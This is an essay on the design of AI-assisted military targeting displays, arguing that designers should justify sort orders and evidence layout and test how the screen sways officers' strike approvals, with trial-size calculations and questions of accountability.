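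Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition doesn't settle who should set the weights, because designers and commanders are both among the people whose reasons a system may have to track. The natural answer is to let the commander set them, within legal limits. At the XVIII Airborne Corps, a display could follow the target priorities that the commander has already approved.

This answer works only in part. Commanders state their priorities mostly in words, so someone, likely an engineer, has to turn "avoid civilian harm where possible" into a number. A commander approving the number may not know whether 1 or 2 is closer to what she meant. It would probably help to show her how each number would rank a familiar list. She could see that one puts C first and the other puts B first, and say which she would have chosen. But her judgment about those cases may not fit the next operation, and she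 may have delegated the whole matter to staff.

The objection still holds when the weights are hidden or nobody with authority over the strike chose them. In those cases, the designer's values rather than the commander's determine which of two acceptable targets an officer sees first. An officer who knew the weights could correct for them, so hiding them also makes the third part of the test harder to pass.

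### Following a good list blindly

The hardest objection concerns a display that passes every part of the test. Suppose the list is excellent, the commander chose its weights, and the officer approves whatever is at the top. A new clinic next to a target would move that target down the list, so the strikes track the reasons for and against them even though the officer doesn't.

Grundmann describes a case with the same structure. The members of a political party refuse to believe that their charismatic leader is guilty of murder, although the evidence proves it. The party's public relations manager, who knows the truth, presents him in a way that makes him look cold and suspicious, and the members come to believe he is guilty. The evidence motivated the manager but did not persuade the members, who would have reacted the same way without it. Grundmann thinks they nonetheless know that their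 leader is guilty, provided the manager is well informed, means well and succeeds reliably. By the same reasoning, the officer with the excellent list might know that a strike is justified, even if the only reason she could give is that it was first on the list.

Levy could answer that an officer who trusts a reliable list is responding to a reason. That is often true. Commanders have always relied on analysts to identify blurred shapes, and an officer who has checked a system's record may rely on it in the same way. But she has judged for herself only that the list deserves trust. She has left it to whoever set the weights to judge whether this strike is worth this danger to the people next door. That makes the decision to strike much less clearly her own than the decision to rely on the list.

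Parmer's account gives a better reply because it considers what the person approving strikes would do if the facts were different. Suppose she has agreed with the list on fifty entries in a row, and the next entry has a note saying that a clinic opened next door yesterday. If she reconsiders, her earlier agreement was probably her own judgment too, since she would have departed from the list if she had seen a reason to. If she approves the strike without reading the note, she probably wasn't judging the earlier entries either.

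This reply identifies the officer who still guides herself, but it doesn't fix the test. The third part is whether an officer can notice and discount a misleading feature, which depends mostly on the display. Whether she does so depends on her training, the time she has and whether anyone will ask for her reasons. A display can pass all three parts even when the officer using it has stopped deciding, so passing can't establish that an approval is hers. A record of good results can't establish this either, because an attentive officer and one who follows the list blindly approve much the same strikes as long as the list is right.

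## What designers of targeting tools should have to show

No display can make an officer judge a strike for herself, but an armed force can still ask a good deal of the people who design one. It shouldn't ask for neutrality, because every display requires choices, and almost any choice will sway someone. But the designer decides what to leave out and what to put at the top, and owes a reason for those decisions beyond the fact that some choice was necessary.

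A designer should have to justify in writing each design choice the display requires, and measure how it affects officers' decisions. The measurement is needed because a layout that looks sensible can have effects that nobody expected. If designers had to answer only for the effects they knew about, it would be in vendors' interest never to look for others.

### What current rules say about displays

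Existing rules require much less. The main American one, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires interfaces on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be easy for trained operators to understand, to give feedback on the system's status, and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet all of these requirements and still sort targets by an arbitrary number. The directive also categorizes weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, and software that only recommends targets falls outside these categories.

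A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software as well as drones and munitions. Its proposed definition still concerns agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it could exclude a program that ranks targets and waits for an officer. But the paper would also include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably cover that program.

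Some American politicians want the update to cover recommendation software. US senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how it would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendation systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft was not law, and the phrase doesn't specify where a designer should put the estimate of civilian deaths.

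Legal reviews are another possible check. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a debate over whether decision-support software needs a fresh review when its model is updated, retrained or replaced, and recommends that Australia publish a rule on this. A rule tied to the model would miss some changes that matter. If a contractor moved the estimate of civilian harm to a second page, officers might approve more strikes, but no review would follow because the model had not changed.

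Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to Article 36 reviews. It requires the use of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles and come with proportionate controls. None of these requirements specifically covers how a screen presents targets. The Cove complains that the policy sets no operational standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a machine's recommendation, and notes that the doctrine that might supply one is still under review. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, ask for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both phrases describe what people should do but don't specify how targets should be displayed.

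In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may turn the judgment of whether civilian harm is excessive into a numerical calculation. The paper belongs to a series of expert notes for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and it gives her views, not the Commission's. She wants fixed points in the targeting process for legal decisions, and software that leaves people time to think. She also objects to systems that give a commander a few options without revealing how many others there were or how the software ranked them. That objection comes close to a requirement for displays, though most of her proposals concern procedure and training.

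*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), from the US Army War College, is the most detailed recent proposal, although it is Pfaff's own and not Army policy. It suggests 13 measures for AI-enabled command systems. One assesses how well a system conveys the limits of its knowledge, and another assesses whether its output helps staff interpret the situation and form hypotheses. Pfaff also wants interfaces to show uncertainty without overwhelming the user. But none of the 13 measures tests whether officers choose differently when the same facts are arranged differently.

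Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most of the documents above call for human judgment, but not for checks on whether a particular screen interferes with it. The requirements below are inferences from the argument about framing. Some overlap with existing proposals, but no document described here contains all of them.

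### What a designer would have to justify

The commander should choose the sort key, and the reason for it should be short enough to fit in a heading that the officer can read. "Sorted by time left, so that nothing expires unread" gives her a reason to start at the top without suggesting that she should approve the targets there. "Sorted by relevance" gives her no useful information. The heading should also give the number of candidates left out and the rule that excluded them. A vendor could enforce the commander's choice by shipping the software without a default sort key, so that it can't produce a list until someone with authority has picked one. If two targets don't differ in any relevant way, the software should put them in random order.

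Evidence against a strike should be as easy to see as evidence for it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses defeaters, which signal that a recommendation may be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different answer. For a suspected weapons store, "database entry nine years old" would be an undercutting defeater and "bakery vans leave every morning" would be a rebutting one. If an old database entry did cause the strike on the school in Minab, the officer most needed to see how old the entry was.

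"As easy to see" means on the same page, in the same size of type, with no extra clicks. The two sides don't need the same amount of evidence, since inventing doubts about a well-documented missile launcher would also mislead the officer. The designer can't show an explanation of why the software picked the target instead. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced officers' reluctance to take a machine's advice.

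Rejecting a target should be no harder than approving it. Giving each verdict the same number of clicks is the easy part. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when an organisation demands a long justification from anyone who disagrees with the machine's recommendation, disagreeing takes more effort and people may become less willing to do it. The software should therefore ask for a reason for both verdicts or for neither. How headquarters reviews the verdicts also matters. If it questions every rejection but only one approval in a hundred, officers will soon learn that approving causes them less trouble.

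The software should also log what each officer saw: the entries in order, their wording and scores, the sort key, the software version, and the pages the officer opened. The Cove proposes a record of each AI-derived strike that names the model, its confidence, the human checks and any doubts about the training data. That record would help investigators trace a bad recommendation, but they still wouldn't know whether a warning about a clinic was beside the approve button or on another page. The log also has to include rejected and unopened entries, so that investigators can distinguish the targets officers turned down from those they never reached.

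### Two tests

Testers can run the display with officers, changing one thing at a time. In the first test, they change only features that are not reasons for or against a strike, such as the colour of the outlines, the positions of the two buttons or the order of a pair of tied entries. Approvals should stay the same. In the second test, they change a reason and keep the presentation the same. Half the officers see a warehouse with nobody nearby, and the other half see the same warehouse with six civilians next door. The officers who see the civilians should approve the strike less often.

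A display needs to pass both tests. If officers approve everything, the colour of the outline won't affect their approvals, so the display passes the first test perfectly. Only the second test shows that they aren't looking at the evidence.

In the second test, the testers should also add the civilians to the evidence without changing the machine's score or ranking. Otherwise, six civilians next door might lower the warehouse's score and move it down the list. An officer who simply follows the list would then approve the warehouse less often and appear to have noticed the civilians.

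| How officers decide | Tied entries change places | Civilians appear, ranking stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No change | No change |
| Approve whatever is at the top | Different targets approved | No change |
| Weigh the evidence | No change | Fewer approvals |

Testers should compare approvals target by target, because the overall rate can stay the same even when officers approve different targets. To check whether officers can discount a misleading feature, testers could also mislabel a few practice targets and count how often officers catch the mistake.

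It is harder to decide how far approvals ought to fall when the civilians appear. One benchmark is a panel of experienced officers who judge the same cases from written files, with plenty of time and no machine recommendation. Suppose the panel approves 90 percent of strikes on the warehouse with nobody nearby and 30 percent with the six civilians, while officers using the display approve 88 and 75 percent. Approvals fall by 60 points for the panel but only 13 for the officers using the display, so many of those officers are probably overlooking the civilians or giving them too little weight. The panel isn't a neutral standard, because a written file also has an order and wording, but its members have had time to reread the file and argue about it.

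Aviation researchers have made similar comparisons. In a simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters did, ignoring cockpit instruments that contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

### How many decisions a trial needs

A difference that large shows up in a small trial, but the effect of a sort order or a colour may be only a few points. Let p1 and p2 be the approval rates on two versions of a display. Testers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. For that, each version needs about

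n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

decisions. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that go with 5 and 80 percent.

To detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 decisions per version. For a shift from 50 to 60 percent, it gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385, which rounds up to 390 for a small margin. Doubling the effect cuts the required number of decisions to about a quarter. Detecting the pilots' 50-point difference would have required only about a dozen decisions per version.

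Two versions with 1,560 decisions each require 3,120 decisions. At 72 seconds per decision, that is about 62 hours of officers' time, or 48 minutes for each of 78 officers judging 40 targets. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but 40 decisions by the same officer are not, because some people approve more readily than others. If each officer used only one version, a few officers in one group who approve unusually readily could distort the result. It is better for every officer to judge 20 targets with each version, and to swap the two sets of targets for the next officer. Differences between officers, and between targets, then mostly cancel out.

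The first test gives vendors an incentive to run small trials, because they want to find no difference and a small trial is the easiest way to find none. With 50 decisions per version, testers would miss a real shift from 50 to 60 percent more than four times in five. Vendors should therefore have to show that any shift is small, not just that their trial didn't find one.

For example, the armed force could set a limit of five points in advance and require the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in approval to fall within it. With 1,560 decisions per version and approval near 50 percent, the interval extends 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. A display with a measured difference of one point would pass, because its interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5. With 390 decisions per version, the interval extends 7 points each way, so no display could pass.

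A limit of five points may be too loose. In a campaign that reviewed 26,000 targets and approved half of them, a shift of that size would mean 1,300 more or fewer strikes. Testing to a limit of 2.5 points would require about four times as many decisions, or some 250 hours of officers' time, which is still a small burden compared with 650 mistaken strikes.

### Prompts that question the officer

Some researchers want displays to deliberately slow users' acceptance of recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend Reflection Machines, programs that prompt users with questions about a recommendation. In medicine, such a program might draw attention to an unusual patient or prompt the doctor to consider a less likely diagnosis. A targeting tool might prompt the user to consider what else a building could be. The case for these prompts is mostly conceptual so far and doesn't include a trial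 with targeting officers.

Jovchevski and colleagues think that prompts are less likely than recommendations to produce blind deference, because a question doesn't assert a fact that the user could defer to. This is plausible, but questions still direct attention. "Could a family be living upstairs?" and "Could the launcher be gone by noon?" are both fair questions about the same target, and they would probably lead some officers to different verdicts. A prompt is part of the display, so its designer should have to justify and test it like any other part.

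The test should show whether a prompt makes officers better at judging targets or only more reluctant to approve them. Suppose that without the prompt they approve 80 percent of sound targets and 40 percent of unsound ones. If the prompt changes these figures to 78 and 25 percent, it is helping them tell the two apart. If both figures drop by ten points, the prompt has mainly made approval less convenient, and another inconvenience might have had the same effect.

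Prompts also take time. Adding 20 seconds to each 72-second decision would cut an eight-hour shift from 400 targets to 313. If the prompt appeared for only one target in five, perhaps those with the most civilians nearby or with conflicting evidence, the officer could still review 379. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that prompts don't suit decisions people must make within seconds. The legal officer in The Cove's scenario has 30 seconds to advise the commander. The article proposes a script of five questions for such moments, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer.

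Officers may learn to answer the prompts without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user wrote. These would make it harder to type "checked" every time, but would take even longer. A prompt that appears only before approval also biases the display against striking. Designers can often defend this bias because a strike is irreversible and staff can usually return to a rejected target, but that defence fails if the target is a launcher about to fire on a town.

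The Cove also proposes a second authoriser for the riskier AI-recommended strikes. If both people see the same screen, an arrangement that misled the first could easily mislead the second. The second authoriser would be a better check if she saw the evidence in a different order and didn't know the first authoriser's verdict.

### Time, secrecy and realism

Most of these requirements would not slow down an officer who has ten minutes to stop a missile launcher. Testers can run the trials before the software reaches her, she does not have to maintain the log, and a reject button next to the approve button takes no time to find. Reading the contrary evidence does take time. If she has no time to read it, she is approving strikes without knowing the case against them, and her commander should have to decide in writing which kinds of target are urgent enough for that.

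Governments may be unwilling to wait even for the trials. Gallego quotes NSPM-11's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubts that 90 days is enough time to analyse the risks of a new directive. A trial that takes 78 officers less than an hour each is a small barrier, though writing realistic cases for it would take much longer.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the results than to skip the tests. An enemy that learned the sort key could try to make its launchers look unimportant, so the key may have to stay classified. But testers need to see only the screens and the decisions, not the workings of the model, and a military test organisation can employ people with the right clearances. The testers should not work for the vendor or the programme office that wants the software in service. Outsiders would have to trust them, which is a real loss, but legislators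 with access to classified material could read the full results.

Trials also differ from war, and planting errors in them widens the difference. Pfaff describes an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Officers who see a wrong label every few minutes will stay alert, but they might miss one after three months of nearly faultless recommendations. A short trial can therefore make a display look safer than it is.

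The log can partly solve this problem. If the software shuffles tied targets in real operations, comparing the approval rates of those listed first and second measures the effect of position without putting anyone at extra risk. Suppose a cell of 20 officers reviews 8,000 entries in a shift and 2 percent of the entries belong to tied pairs. The cell would review 80 pairs per shift, giving 1,600 decisions for each position after 20 shifts. This comparison covers only ties, where order probably matters most, and it can't show what happens when civilians appear in the evidence. To test that, the force would have to replay old cases during exercises, because planting invented targets in a live queue would be reckless when somebody might strike one.

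### Passing the tests under a bad policy

A display can pass every test and still help carry out a terrible policy. If a commander gives civilian deaths almost no weight, the software can rank targets accordingly, and officers can respond to the facts just as the commander wishes. A panel of officers from the same command may share the commander's values, in which case comparing the display with the panel's verdicts won't expose those values.

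The tests can sometimes show that a policy has an effect its writers say they didn't intend. Dorsey discusses the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. The cutoff determines who decides on a strike, and isn't supposed to determine whether the harm is excessive. Suppose the cutoff is ten, and testers vary the expected deaths for the same target from six to nine. If officers are weighing the harm, approvals should fall as expected deaths rise. If they approve nearly every strike up to nine, they may be treating the cutoff as an allowance.

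Otherwise the requirements help mainly by putting the policy in writing. If a commander has to state why the list ignores civilian deaths, a military lawyer, a court or a parliamentary committee can challenge the stated reasons. Critics can't do much with a ranking that nobody admits to having chosen. But no standard for displays can stop a government that is content with its policy from reading those reasons and changing nothing.

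### Who answers for a failure

Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the American rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to authorise, direct and operate them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An officer who approves a recommended strike should answer for it in the same way. Others may also have to answer for it, and the log would help to identify them.

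Suppose a strike hits a clinic. If a warning was next to the approve button and the officer had time to read it, she has to explain why she went ahead. If the warning was two clicks away, and the vendor's own trials had shown that most officers missed it there, the vendor is at fault, and so is the official who accepted the software knowing those results. If the commander had ordered the cell to spend 20 seconds on each target, the commander is responsible for making proper checking impossible. If the clinic was missing from the database because nobody had updated it for years, the people in charge of the records have to explain why.

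Several of these can be true of the same strike, and blaming the vendor as well doesn't clear the officer. Even with the warning two clicks away, she may have had time to look and a good reason to suspect that someone was in the building. The legal consequences would be uneven, though, because the law of armed conflict has rules for soldiers who carry out unlawful attacks and for commanders who fail to prevent them, but provides much less recourse against a company whose screen made a bad approval more likely. An armed force can deal with part of this in the contract, by making payment depend on the tests and requiring the vendor to disclose every trial it has run, including those that went badly. If an official buys the software without asking for any trials, the vendor may be able to say truthfully that it didn't know how its screen affected officers, and the official should then have to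 explain why nobody found out.
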